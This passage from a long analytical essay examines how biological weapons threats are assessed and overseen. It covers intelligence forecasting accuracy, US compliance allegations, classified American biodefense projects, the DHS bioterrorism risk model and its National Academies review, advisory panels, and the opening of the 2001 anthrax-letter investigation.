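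Part of the pattern may come from what analysts could observe. They could see Libya and Iraq buying equipment, which made those countries look more capable than they were, while Biopreparat's civilian cover made the Soviet program look smaller than it was. Laipson adds that analysts lean toward overestimating threats because they see their job as warning of danger and find it unnatural to suggest that things may be better than they appear.

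### Forecasts that researchers have counted

There have been too few weapons programs to measure statistically how accurate estimates of them were. Intelligence organizations also make thousands of everyday forecasts that could be measured this way, but most do not track their own accuracy, as Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*.

A Canadian unit is an exception. For *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes collected 1,514 forecasts from its reports of 2005 to 2011. The unit's analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability, and experts on each subject later determined what had happened. The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074. Someone who always gave the overall frequency of the events as the probability would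 have scored 0.240. Distinguishing events that happened from events that did not lowered the analysts' score by 0.182 from that level, while a slight mismatch between their probabilities and the actual frequencies raised it by 0.016. Most of that mismatch was underconfidence, which was greater on difficult questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers.

Tetlock and Mellers objected that the questions may have been easy. About 96 percent of the forecasts covered less than a year, and experts rated their difficulty only afterwards, when hindsight could affect the rating. A good score is also easier to get where little changes, as it is for someone forecasting the weather in Phoenix. Mandel and Barnes tested this objection in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, using 3,622 forecasts. They again found high accuracy and underconfidence in the 2,013 they could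 score. The analysts did as well on the reports' most important judgments as on the rest.

The evidence on whether access to secrets improves forecasts is weaker. The US intelligence agencies' research arm sponsored a forecasting tournament in which volunteers worked from public information. Tetlock and Mellers, whose group won, report that their best teams scored about as well as the Canadian analysts over similar periods. They also cite a 2013 Washington Post column in which David Ignatius reported that the top forecasters had done about 30 percent better than intelligence analysts with access to secret data. Readers of the column could not check the questions or scores behind that figure.

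Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the accuracy of intelligence reports with that of a classified prediction market, where cleared US analysts bet on future events. The market's average Brier score was 0.188 and the reports' was 0.252 (lower is better). The reports gave no probabilities that could be scored, so five other analysts made their own forecasts, then read the reports and judged what probability each implied. *Too soon to tell* (Mandel 2019) found that these judgments tracked the five analysts' own opinions, which makes 0.252 an unreliable score for the reports. The five analysts' initial forecasts scored 0.194, about as good as the market's. Their forecasts after reading the reports scored 0.150, either because the reports were informative or because newer information had arrived by then. Everyone involved had a clearance, so the study can't show how much access to classified information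 improved accuracy.

None of these results transfers easily to weapons programs. The Canadian analysts mostly predicted whether events would happen within months, and the outcomes were visible. Analysts judging whether North Korea has a biological weapon are estimating a present fact that its government is trying to hide, and they may wait decades to learn whether they were right. Mandel and Barnes also had to leave out about 20 percent of the numerical forecasts because the outcomes were ambiguous. They showed that this made little difference to the overall score, but most estimates of biological weapons programs have ambiguous outcomes.

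### What the United States alleges now

In its April 2025 compliance report, the State Department made its firmest accusations against Russia and North Korea. It assessed that both have offensive biological weapons programs and are violating the Biological Weapons Convention. It said that Russia absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it, can produce and deploy agents for a range of military purposes, and is renovating a military institute at Sergiyev Posad that once worked on viral weapons. It also said that North Korea has a dedicated national program and has had some capability since at least the 1960s.

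The department is more cautious about the other two countries, China and Iran. It believes China had a biological weapons program from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, but lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated it. It also says that Chinese military institutions conduct toxin research with possible weapons uses. It assesses that Iran has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research and could turn legitimate work to weapons if its leaders ordered it, but does not know whether those leaders have directed anyone to keep that option open.

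Outsiders can't judge how accurate these claims are, partly because the public text includes little of the evidence. They also have no way to establish the facts themselves. The treaty's 189 members have no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*), and the United States helped to end negotiations on a verification agreement in 2001. Members are supposed to file annual declarations, but North Korea last did so in 1990, and Russia has never declared its military sites. Even a full inspection might not settle the claim about Iran, because that claim is largely about intent.

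The changes from one report to the next are also hard to interpret. Before 2021 the department said Russia had not satisfactorily documented the end of the Soviet program. In the 2021 edition, quoted in a bill before the US Congress, it said Russia "maintains an offensive BW program". The public can't tell whether the change came from new evidence or a new reading of old evidence. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia was the only country in the biological section of the 2018 report, yet the department now says it has addressed Iran's compliance every year since 1993. It may have put the 2018 entry on Iran in a classified annex.

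Some of the department's claims are easier to check. For example, it says that China "probably is unable to make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation". An engineer or a trade economist could test that with patents, product catalogs and customs data, without access to secret information.

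## Classified American biodefense projects

The United States accuses other countries of hiding weapons work in laboratories they call defensive, and some of its own secret research has raised the same suspicion. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), published on September 4, disclosed that the CIA and the Pentagon had been copying the main steps a state or terrorist group would take to build a biological arsenal. Officials said they were trying to understand the threat. The agencies had finished two projects and were planning a third.

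### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

The CIA started Clear Vision in 1997 under Gene Johnson, one of its senior scientists. The agency had reports that at least one country was trying to buy small Soviet-designed germ bombs and wanted to know how much damage they could do. After failing to find or buy one, it built a model that lacked a fuse and other essential parts, and tested it at Battelle, a military contractor, with a harmless substitute for the germs.

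CIA lawyers approved the plan because its intent was defensive. The White House learned of the project only after it had begun, and some of President Clinton's aides thought the benefits did not justify the risks. A White House lawyer then led a review by several departments, which found no treaty violation, and the work continued. Officials debated the question again after the tests ended in 2000 but could not agree. The CIA closed the project in Clinton's last year in office.

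The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency assembled Bacchus, a small production plant in the Nevada desert, from commercially available materials to find out how easily a terrorist group or hostile state could do the same. According to *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001), the agency apparently also wanted to know whether such a plant gives off signs that would help others detect it. The plant made only harmless substitutes. Former Clinton officials said that the Pentagon never reported the plant to the White House and that nobody briefed the president on any of the secret projects, although he took a strong interest in biological weapons.

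Project Jefferson belonged to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which had also circulated Curveball's reports. In 1997 Russian scientists reported that a modified anthrax strain resisted Russia's own vaccine in hamsters. American officials asked for a sample to test the American vaccine, but Russia repeatedly promised one and did not send it. The CIA drew up plans to recreate the strain, then hesitated because it had no specific report that an adversary was trying to turn it into a weapon. The DIA took over the idea in 2001. Pentagon lawyers found it lawful, and officials expected the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, to approve it within weeks. At a Pentagon briefing on the day of the disclosure, spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said that nobody in the United States had yet made the strain, and that the Pentagon planned to proceed once it had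 finished its legal reviews and briefed Congress, according to International Information Programs' *Transcript* (2001).

Clarke said the work had gone through a "heavy consultation process", and the CIA said it had briefed National Security Council staff and the relevant congressional committees. But officials from both administrations worried that no central system vetted such projects. Lawyers had reviewed individual projects, but apparently nobody had considered how all three would look together. A former senior official in the Clinton White House conceded that someone should have had that job.

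### What the treaty allows

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention allows some work with dangerous organisms. Its members promise not to develop, produce, acquire or stockpile biological agents or toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people, justifies both the kind and the amount. A laboratory may therefore keep a deadly organism to test a vaccine. A second clause bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", with no exception for protective work.

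The treaty neither defines defensive research nor sets numerical limits, but the purpose must justify the quantity, whatever its size. Clarke nonetheless told reporters that the treaty permitted "small, limited quantities". She could not say how much of the anthrax strain the DIA intended to make.

Officials disagreed about whether the ban on weapons allowed Clear Vision. A State Department official held that it prohibited governments from building even a partial model of a germ bomb, for any reason. "A bomb is a bomb is a bomb," another official said. The CIA maintained that it had the legal authority to conduct such tests. Under the strict reading, a government can't build even a harmless copy of an enemy's device to learn how to protect people from it. But if a defensive purpose is enough to make a project legal, judging its legality depends heavily on the builder's word, and both the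 Soviet Union and Iraq had described their weapons programs as defensive.

Outside experts were divided too. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, said the research, as reporters described it to him, was "foolish, but not illegal". He said such experiments could be justified, but that governments should do them openly, where scientists and the public can examine them.

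Deciding whether a secret project is lawful involves the same kind of judgment as a threat assessment. Reviewers have to establish what the staff did, what they intended, and whether the materials fit the stated purpose. They get most of those facts from the people who run the project, and the first lawyers to review Clear Vision and Jefferson worked for the organizations that wanted to carry them out. In an ordinary legal dispute, an opponent would contest the facts before a judge, but people who don't know a project exists cannot challenge it. Epstein (2007) pointed out in *Biodefense in the Department of Homeland Security FY08 Science and Technology Budget* that American law makes it a crime to violate the convention. That gives officials and contractors a strong reason to be careful, but prosecutors can act only if they learn of a violation.

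Secrecy may also have led the United States to give up a way of checking on other countries. Weeks before the disclosures, the Bush administration had rejected a draft agreement that would have required the treaty's members to declare certain defensive research sites and open them to international inspectors. Officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection. Clarke denied this, saying "Absolutely not", but also objected that the agreement would reveal information about American biodefense.

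### The center at Fort Detrick

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the anthrax letters that followed, the U.S. government spent far more on biodefense. Tucker's *Biological Threat Assessment* puts annual federal spending to protect civilians at $414 million at the time of the attacks, and the administration's request for 2005 at about $7.6 billion. The new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used part of its share to set up the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Scientists there analyze evidence from suspected biological attacks and do experiments to fill gaps in what the government knows about threats, including those in its bioterrorism risk model.

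The department first intended to classify all of the center's work, according to Okutani's *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (2007). A 2004 presentation described plans to study most stages of an attack, including the use of genetically engineered organisms. Critics, including Leonard, warned that such research might violate the treaty, or look to other countries as if it did.

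DHS then said it would publish as much as possible. Officials told Okutani that the center had 35 to 50 projects a year and classified only a few from the start, because these drew on intelligence. It could classify others later if their results exposed a weakness. But DHS also prepared for much more secrecy. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007) reports that DHS designed the laboratory so that the entire building could hold highly classified work, and expected over 95 percent of an eventual staff of about 120 to need top-level clearances.

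In 2005 DHS set up an internal process to check that its research complied with the treaty. Project leaders describe their work and answer 22 questions about its purpose, materials and equipment. A compliance office sorts the projects by how much concern they might raise, and a group of senior officials, chaired by the deputy secretary, makes the decision. The members read a two- or three-paragraph summary of each project in the lowest category. For the most sensitive projects, they hear from the program manager and must sign. If the members disagree, the secretary of homeland security decides.

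That is more scrutiny than Bacchus seems to have had. However, by mid-2007 the group had reviewed hundreds of projects in only four meetings, averaging at least 50 per meeting, so its members must have relied heavily on how the compliance office sorted them. That office is separate from the research programs but belongs to the same directorate. Okutani does not report whether the group had ever rejected a project, so an outsider can't tell whether the reviewers were lenient or the projects were sound.

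Critics wanted people from other agencies or the White House to take part. In 2007 a presidential directive created an interagency review group, but the government did not publish the group's membership or procedures. Battelle, whose subsidiary runs the center, also formed an advisory council to review the center's science. Battelle did not name the council's members, who could express concerns but had no authority to recommend changes.

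Battelle's subsidiary has since won a second contract to run the center, worth up to $480.6 million over as long as ten years, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Awards Battelle $481 Million To Manage Biodefense Center*. In 2017 the Trump administration proposed closing the center, but Congress continued to fund it.

### Building a threat in order to study it

Critics of this research fear that it can justify itself. Officials imagine a weapon, and a laboratory builds part of it to see whether it is possible. If the laboratory succeeds, officials have evidence of a threat and a reason to pay for more research. If it fails, the research can still continue, because officials can suppose that an adversary has done better.

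Something similar happened in the Second World War. In 1942 a committee of American scientists concluded that biological warfare was feasible and even probable, although the government knew little about enemy programs. Planners then concentrated on what such weapons could do and largely stopped asking how likely anyone was to use them. The Americans and British assumed that their enemies had probably made the same advances they had. An intelligence paper from January 1944 called it "safe to assume" that Germany was ahead of them in anthrax experiments, but Germany had no anthrax weapon. By the end of the war the United States had spent $44 million (about $500 million in 2006 dollars), and the American and British programs were far more sophisticated than Germany's or Japan's. Okutani worries that biodefense researchers could again "expand the threat space" by developing something nobody else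 had attempted.

Bacchus is open to a related objection. Pentagon officials said the plant showed how easily a terrorist could build one, but the Pentagon's own experts had built it. If such experts would succeed nine times out of ten whether or not terrorists could, their success is almost no evidence that terrorists could. Terrorists might lack the practical skills that Vogel emphasizes. An outside reviewer could have asked what the builders already knew, how much help they had, and whether less experienced people had tried. The objection applies less to the plant's other purpose, identifying the signs that give away a working plant, since those signs may not depend much on who built it.

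Jefferson responded to a result that Russian scientists had published, not to an imagined threat. The CIA's hesitation was still a useful check on whether anyone was likely to use the strain as a weapon, and the project avoided this check by moving to another agency. The DIA could reply that improving a vaccine takes years and that American intelligence had missed most of the Soviet program, so waiting for a specific warning would have been unwise. That is a good argument for testing the vaccine, but outside experts could have debated whether it also justified making the strain instead of continuing to press Russia for a sample.

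### Open research or cleared reviewers

John Steinbruner, who directed the University of Maryland center that published Okutani's paper, wanted to end secret threat research altogether. In *The Protective Oversight of Highly Consequential Biological Research*, he argues that classified government programs are a more imminent danger than terrorism. Governments that can't see one another's work become suspicious, and their competing programs might create the threats they are meant to defeat. He proposed putting all such research under public health authorities and requiring it to be transparent.

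Epstein also preferred openness and accepted that secret research invites doubts about its scientific quality and lawfulness. But he would have classified the small part of the work that might help terrorists, and let as many people with security clearances as possible review it, including some from outside the US government. He said outsiders would not see DHS's internal review as independent, however rigorous it was.

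Epstein also proposed that research should count as protective only if its results directly inform a particular decision or help build a particular defense. Research done just to "see what is possible" would not qualify. Jefferson passes this test fairly easily, since the result could show whether soldiers needed a better vaccine. Bacchus passes as a study of detection, but less clearly as a demonstration of how easy it is to build a plant. Clear Vision passes only if the CIA's measurements could have changed a defensive plan, which the public accounts do not establish.

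The historical evidence partly supports each side. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its weapons program in the 1970s, after the United States had ended its own and made its biodefense research unclassified. American openness did not stop that expansion or end Soviet suspicions. But Alibekov's change of mind after his 1991 tour of American sites suggests that access can persuade people when published assurances don't.

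The disclosures of 2001 partly tested Steinbruner's fear. A European official told Brugger that they would make it easier for other countries to pass off questionable work as biodefense, and that the United States would have been the first to object to such projects elsewhere. Other governments said little publicly, but the September 11 attacks came a week later, and a government that responded to the disclosures by expanding its own secret research would not have announced it. Christian Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, concluded that the American projects made biological attacks more likely by weakening the norm against deliberately causing disease, but that effect is very hard to measure.

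Epstein replied that a country worried about its neighbors' weapons would do better to improve its defenses than to build its own weapons, and that al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons had nothing to do with suspicion of American laboratories. This answers the argument about suspicion, but not the risk that someone inside a program will misuse its materials. Openness does not remove that risk, since the FBI eventually blamed the anthrax letters on a scientist at the Army's biodefense laboratory, where most of the research was unclassified.

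The same laboratory is the best evidence that open biodefense can work. In the 1980s, while the government was making its charges about yellow rain and Sverdlovsk, the Army kept its biodefense research unclassified. Its scientists published around 100 papers a year, worked with foreign colleagues, and developed a vaccine against Argentine hemorrhagic fever with researchers in Argentina. But they worked mainly on vaccines and treatments and did little of the research that critics later objected to. Detailed intelligence about threats also remained classified. Their record therefore doesn't show whether Steinbruner's rules would suit a project like Jefferson.

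An official's example in Okutani supports some secrecy. The center identified a threat to the water supply that a simple change in official standards could address, and the government made the change without explaining why. Publishing the finding beforehand might have helped an attacker. It is less clear why such a finding should stay secret once the new standards are in force.

Nobody had fully tried Epstein's proposal by 2007, because the center's outside advisers had little authority. DHS did submit its bioterrorism risk model to a committee of the National Academies, but asked it to judge the method and not the findings.

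## Outside experts with clearances: the 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment

The committee that reviewed the DHS risk model saw more of a secret assessment than most outside critics do. Its members read the classified report, questioned the people who produced it, and published their objections. DHS then published a long rebuttal, so readers without clearances can follow much of the argument.

A 2004 presidential directive required DHS to assess biological threats every two years, to help officials decide which defenses to pay for. DHS gave the work to Battelle and completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006. DHS classified the document Secret and later declassified parts of it for the committee's report, according to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, a commentary by five committee members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008).

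### How DHS ranked the agents

DHS borrowed its method, probabilistic risk assessment, from studies of nuclear reactor accidents. Analysts draw an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever events could take a different course. The DHS tree had 17 stages, from how often a group attacks, through its choice of target and agent, to whether the authorities detect the attack. Each path through the tree is a scenario. The analysts calculated a scenario's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the branches along its path. They multiplied that probability by the number of deaths the scenario would cause, then added the results for all scenarios involving the same agent.

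The number of scenarios for a single agent ranged from 1,184 to 192,928, according to *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the National Academies committee's report. Given the attacker's choice of agent, a typical scenario had a probability of about one in ten billion and a death toll in the tens of thousands. A scenario with that probability and 10,000 deaths adds only a millionth of a death to the agent's expected total.

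DHS got the probabilities from experts, most of them at Battelle, and recorded a spread of possible values for each one instead of a single figure. A computer then drew 500 sets of values and recalculated the tree for each set. Separate models estimated how many people each attack would kill, accounting for medical treatment and, for contagious diseases, person-to-person transmission. DHS then divided each agent's risk by the total for all 28 agents, so that the average risks added up to 1, and ranked the agents on a chart.

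### An attacker who reacts

A terrorist may deliberately choose a weapon for which the target is unprepared, whereas a reactor pipe breaks by accident. Suppose, for example, that experts think an attacker has an 80 percent chance of choosing agent A and a 20 percent chance of choosing agent B. An attack with A would kill 1,000 people and one with B would kill 900. The government can afford only one of three programs: one that would prevent 90 percent of the deaths from A, one that would prevent 90 percent of the deaths from B, or one that would prevent half the deaths from either.

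| Program | Expected deaths if the attacker's probabilities stay fixed | Deaths if the attacker picks the deadlier agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 980 | 1,000 |
| Defend against A | 260 | 900 |
| Defend against B | 818 | 1,000 |
| Partial defense against both | 490 | 500 |

If the attack probabilities are fixed, defending against A looks best by far, with 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 900 = 260 expected deaths. But if the attacker learns of the program and switches to B, 900 people die, compared with at most 500 under the partial defense. Even if the switch isn't certain, expected deaths exceed the 490 forecast for the partial defense if the program raises the chance of an attack with B from 20 percent to more than about 49 percent.

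DHS's event tree did not account for how terrorists might react to new defenses. A new vaccine could lower the estimated deaths from an agent, but the probability that a terrorist would choose that agent stayed at the experts' original estimate.

### What the committee found

In 2006, the National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academies, appointed a 13-member committee under a contract with DHS. Most members were statisticians and specialists in risk and decision analysis, while four came from medicine, microbiology, public health and veterinary science (National Research Council, 2008). Gregory Parnell, a systems engineer at the US Military Academy, was the chair. This mix made sense for judging a mathematical method, but it gave the committee less expertise for judging the biology that went into it.

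Even with access, the members had trouble checking the work. The DHS report did not include a complete mathematical description of the model, and the department wrote one only after the committee asked for it. The committee also consulted Alan Washburn, a retired professor of operations research, who wrote in *Review of BTRA Modeling* (2008) that he had "repeatedly struggled to understand what was actually done". He said that if a journal had sent him the report, he would have returned it and asked for a write-up in mathematics as well as English. He also called it a remarkable accomplishment for the time available.

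The clearest mistake was in a formula for repeated attacks. Suppose that one attack has succeeded, that each further attempt succeeds with probability λ, and that the group stops at its first failure. The expected total number of successful attacks is then 1 + λ + λ² + …, or 1/(1−λ). DHS had used 1 + λ/(1+λ)². With λ = 0.9, the correct answer is 10 attacks, but the DHS formula gives about 1.25. When the committee pointed this out, Battelle supplied a new formula, 1 + λ/(1−λ)², which gives 91 attacks for the same λ.

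The committee also thought DHS had handled the experts' uncertainty badly. At a branch with several outcomes, the probabilities must add up to 1, so an expert can't describe each one independently. Washburn believed the computer's sampling procedure reproduced the experts' stated spread only for the first outcome. The committee added that the spreads made no difference to expected deaths. If an expert thinks the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people is equally likely to be 10 or 30 percent, the expected toll is 200, the same as if the expert had said 20 percent.

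The committee's objection to the rankings was more serious. DHS had divided each agent's risk by the total for all agents but did not report the total, so even a reader with a clearance could not recover the expected number of deaths. The committee pointed out that if a cheap alarm and better quarantine procedures cut deaths from every agent by two-thirds, the shares would stay the same. Dividing by the total did not protect a secret, since the shares were classified too.

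For the same reason, the assessment could not help officials compare bioterrorism with other dangers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an outside group, similarly complained that the assessment gave no indication of how worried the country should be about bioterrorism relative to other forms of terrorism or natural disease.

The committee wanted DHS to calculate which choices would best serve a terrorist's aims, instead of asking experts to predict what a terrorist would choose. Parnell and colleagues argue that before September 11, experts would have given a tiny probability to an attack on the World Trade Center with airliners, and multiplying it by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is weaker than the committee's others. An improbable event can still happen, and DHS added up thousands of scenarios, so the total risk could be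 large even if each scenario's risk looked small. The case for modeling a terrorist's choices is much stronger when officials are deciding what to defend, as in the example of A and B.

The National Academies committee proposed three alternatives in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*. The first was a decision tree in which the attacker picks the most damaging branch. The second was a three-step calculation in which the government invests, the attacker responds, and the government uses what it bought to limit the damage. The third used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does. The committee acknowledged that each might not be enough on its own.

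The committee advised officials not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it, and told DHS to appoint an independent panel of senior experts to oversee the corrections. The National Research Council said that some of the mathematical and statistical mistakes had "corrupted results".

### The security review and the rebuttal

The committee had been less critical in an interim report issued a few months after its first meeting, which called the method "adequate but incomplete". The committee said it received the full assessment only later and changed its mind after reading it. DHS (2008) replied that, according to its security records, copies went to Parnell, another committee member and the Academies in October 2006, before the interim report came out.

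DHS received the draft of the final report in January 2008 to check it for classified information. Its staff also looked for scientific errors and sent the Academies a 22-page rebuttal along with their security findings. The Academies released the report that September. According to a footnote, the committee revised a few statements "that might be misinterpreted" after the security review.

The passages DHS quoted from the draft show some of what changed before publication. Where the draft said the assessment "does not consider intelligent adversaries", the final version says it "does not properly model" them. The draft also said the committee's decision tree "resolves" all the major deficiencies, but the final version says only that it has the potential to. Both changes made the report more accurate, but DHS had a chance to press for them while it was holding up publication, an opportunity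 that an author criticized in a journal normally doesn't have.

The rebuttal dealt with the main criticisms one at a time.

DHS replied that intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims when they supplied the probabilities. It also objected that the committee's models assumed a terrorist who knows which choices will kill the most people, although the government itself often can't predict that. A realistic model would need data on what terrorists believe about the consequences, which DHS did not have. This is a good objection to always planning for the worst case, but it does not justify keeping the probabilities fixed after a new defense appears. In a paper that DHS commissioned for its reply, the risk analysts Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt agreed that analysts must reassess the probabilities when defenses change.

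Ezell and von Winterfeldt also asked seven prominent experts whether event trees were useful for studying terrorism. According to their letter, among the supporting papers in DHS (2008), five agreed and the other two wanted to supplement event trees rather than replace them. That was a fair answer to the draft, which had called the method "the wrong framework". But the experts were not necessarily familiar with the 2006 assessment, so they could not say whether DHS had used event trees well. In its final recommendation, the committee asked for new models "in addition to" event trees, which left little disagreement about the general method.

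DHS said its report and briefings had explained that it produced the rankings by dividing by the total. They had, but that explanation didn't tell readers what the total was. DHS's better answer was that its White House customer had found relative rankings useful, and that it could restore the original figures at the "push of a button".

DHS was most persuasive about the disease models, which the committee had called too complex for the available data. DHS said the committee had examined a model proposed for the 2008 assessment, and that the 2006 assessment had used that type of model for only six contagious agents. DHS also showed that parts of the committee's draft closely followed an e-mail from Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had attended part of one briefing and said he had "only an hour's exposure to the work". In the final report, the committee thanks Lipsitch for allowing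 it to paraphrase his remarks, but keeps the criticism.

The committee had also asked for estimates of economic, agricultural and environmental damage. DHS considered the advice useful and said it had already added such estimates to the 2008 version. But it objected to treating their absence as a reason to reject the 2006 results, which were mainly about deaths and illness.

DHS found only three specific claims of mathematical error and admitted one, in the formula for repeated attacks, which it called a typographical error. It denied that its sampling had the fault Washburn described, and said the experts' spreads were needed to show officials how uncertain the rankings were. DHS argued that the formula had not affected the published results because dividing by the total canceled the error. That is true if the wrong multiplier applied equally to every agent, but some of the error would remain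 if the groups most likely to attack repeatedly also preferred particular agents. DHS added that even without the division, the mistake would have changed the risk by a factor of only about two. The two formulas differ by a factor of two when λ is about 0.6, and the committee had chosen λ = 0.9 only as an illustration.

A reader without a clearance can't tell whether any of these faults changed the ranking of the agents. DHS pointed out that the Academies' own peer reviewers had the same problem. They had read the committee's description of the assessment but not the assessment itself, so they could not have noticed errors in that description.

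### What happened to the assessment

DHS promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008) to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, which left the department to decide which ones qualified. It said it had corrected the formula in the 2008 version and added the wider kinds of damage, and that it planned to explore other models of attackers starting in the 2009 budget year. It kept the relative rankings, using an improved calculation that committee member Stephen Pollock had helped devise. Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of the changes in the 2008 version would alter the committee's judgment of the method.

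Later changes to the assessment are harder to follow. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, reports that in 2013 DHS and the Department of Health and Human Services agreed to cooperate on modeling medical responses to attacks, and that DHS uses this modeling in its risk assessments. It is unclear from the public record whether the modeled attackers in later versions react to defenses as the committee wanted.

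Officials relied on the assessments less than the argument might suggest. According to GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 such assessments since 2004 but had used them to directly inform two of 12 response plans. The assessments had more influence on research. GAO's *Biothreat Awareness* found that knowledge gaps identified through the bioterrorism assessment largely determined which threats the Fort Detrick center studied. The center could therefore spend years studying an agent that the assessment had overrated.

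### Who appoints a panel and who publishes its report

The committee existed for one review, but the government also has standing panels of cleared outsiders. JASON, founded in 1960, is a group of a few dozen scientists, mostly academics, who spend part of each summer on questions from government agencies. It began with physicists and is best known for work on nuclear weapons and other defense technology, but it has added biologists since the 1990s. The Defense Science Board was set up to give the Secretary of Defense independent advice. In 2008, one of its task forces examined safety and security in the Pentagon's biological laboratories. In the Biological Sciences Experts Group, outside life scientists with clearances advise the intelligence agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence created the group after the WMD Commission urged the agencies to seek more advice from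 biologists.

| Panel | Who chooses the members | Who sets the question | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies committee | The Academies, after inviting public comment on the names | The sponsor and the Academies, in a contract | The Academies, after a security review |
| JASON | Existing members | The sponsor, though JASON can decline | The sponsor |
| Defense Science Board | The Secretary of Defense | Pentagon officials, sometimes at Congress's request | The Pentagon |
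| Biological Sciences Experts Group | Intelligence officials | Intelligence officials | Intelligence officials |

Government officials generally don't have to respond to these panels. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires the president to tell Congress what he will do about the public recommendations of a presidential advisory committee, or why he will do nothing, but it places no such duty on an agency that receives advice from its own board. DHS replied to the Academies at length because the criticism was about to become public. If the report had gone only to the department, officials could have ignored it.

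The power to choose members matters because a sponsor can otherwise fill a panel with people who agree with it. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended its support for JASON after the group refused members the agency had picked. Another Pentagon office soon took over the contract. In 2019 the Pentagon dropped JASON again, and the agency that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories took over as sponsor. JASON kept its independence both times, but only because it found another sponsor. The Defense Science Board had less protection. In 2021 a new Secretary of Defense dismissed its members, along with those of many other Pentagon boards, while he reviewed whether the boards were useful.

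A sponsor can also limit what a panel finds by asking a narrow question. DHS asked the Academies how to improve its method, and complained when the committee questioned the scope of the assessment and how DHS presented its results. Nobody had asked the committee to check whether the intelligence about terrorists was sound, and its members said the reliability of the data was outside their task. If that intelligence was wrong, even a perfect model would have produced a wrong ranking. The Academies accepted a similar limit when they later reviewed the science in the FBI's anthrax investigation.

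Even in this fairly open dispute, the same few experts kept reappearing. Three of the seven experts whom DHS cited against the committee had already helped check the committee's report. Vicki Bier and Henry Willis reviewed the draft, and John Garrick oversaw the review. Von Winterfeldt, who helped conduct the poll, had earlier briefed the committee. None of this was improper, and Garrick and Willis evidently felt free to support a method that the draft had attacked. But counting the reviewers and the polled experts as separate groups would overstate the number of independent opinions.

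Members of the committee also had their own methods to promote. Parnell wrote the appendix that recommended the decision tree, and according to DHS he had been presenting it at conferences as the best solution. Another member, Gerald Brown, was an author of the appendix on the three-step calculation. The leading specialists in a small field have often invented one of the competing methods, so a panel that excluded them would lose much of its expertise. Even fewer reviewers are available for secret biology, because they must also have a clearance or be willing to wait for one. A university biologist has a good reason to decline a clearance, since accepting one may mean submitting later writing for official approval.

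Experts with clearances can also disagree, as panels on the "Havana syndrome" showed. American officials in Cuba began reporting strange noises, headaches and dizziness in 2016. JASON, which had access to classified material, concluded in 2018 that crickets had probably made many of the recorded noises, and that no single source of sound or radio energy plausibly explained both the recordings and the symptoms. In 2020 a National Academies committee without classified access judged pulsed radio energy the most plausible explanation for the most distinctive cases. In 2022 an intelligence panel with classified access also found pulsed radio energy plausible. The starting point may have mattered more than access, since JASON began with the physics of the recordings and the other two panels began with the patients' symptoms. Most of the intelligence agencies concluded in 2023 that a foreign adversary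 was very unlikely to be responsible, though two moved closer to even odds on parts of the question in January 2025. JASON's report stayed secret until 2021. By then, two biologists had published a paper identifying the cricket from a recording released by the Associated Press, which anyone could compare with the insect's call.

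## The anthrax letters: the FBI's science and its outside reviews

In September 2008, the same month the National Academies published their criticism of the DHS risk model, the FBI announced that it would ask them to review its scientific evidence on the anthrax letters of 2001. Katsnelson reported in *NAS to review anthrax evidence* that this evidence concerned the FBI's chief suspect, an Army microbiologist who had died by suicide that July. Investigators had traced the anthrax to a flask he kept, using genetic tests that did not exist when the letters arrived. Because he had died, no judge or jury would examine those tests or the rest of the case against him.

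### The attacks and the suspects

The letters were postmarked September 18 and October 9, 2001. The September letters went to news organizations and the October letters to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Twenty-two people contracted anthrax and five died. Investigators recovered only four letters, so official accounts differ on the total. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) counts at least five, and GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) counts at least seven.

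The notes in the letters seemed to come from Islamist terrorists, but scientists soon identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, which suggested that they came from a laboratory. Researchers had found that strain in nature only once, in a cow that died in Texas in 1981. The Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick had kept the strain and shared it with other laboratories. The FBI eventually traced it to 15 American laboratories and three foreign ones.

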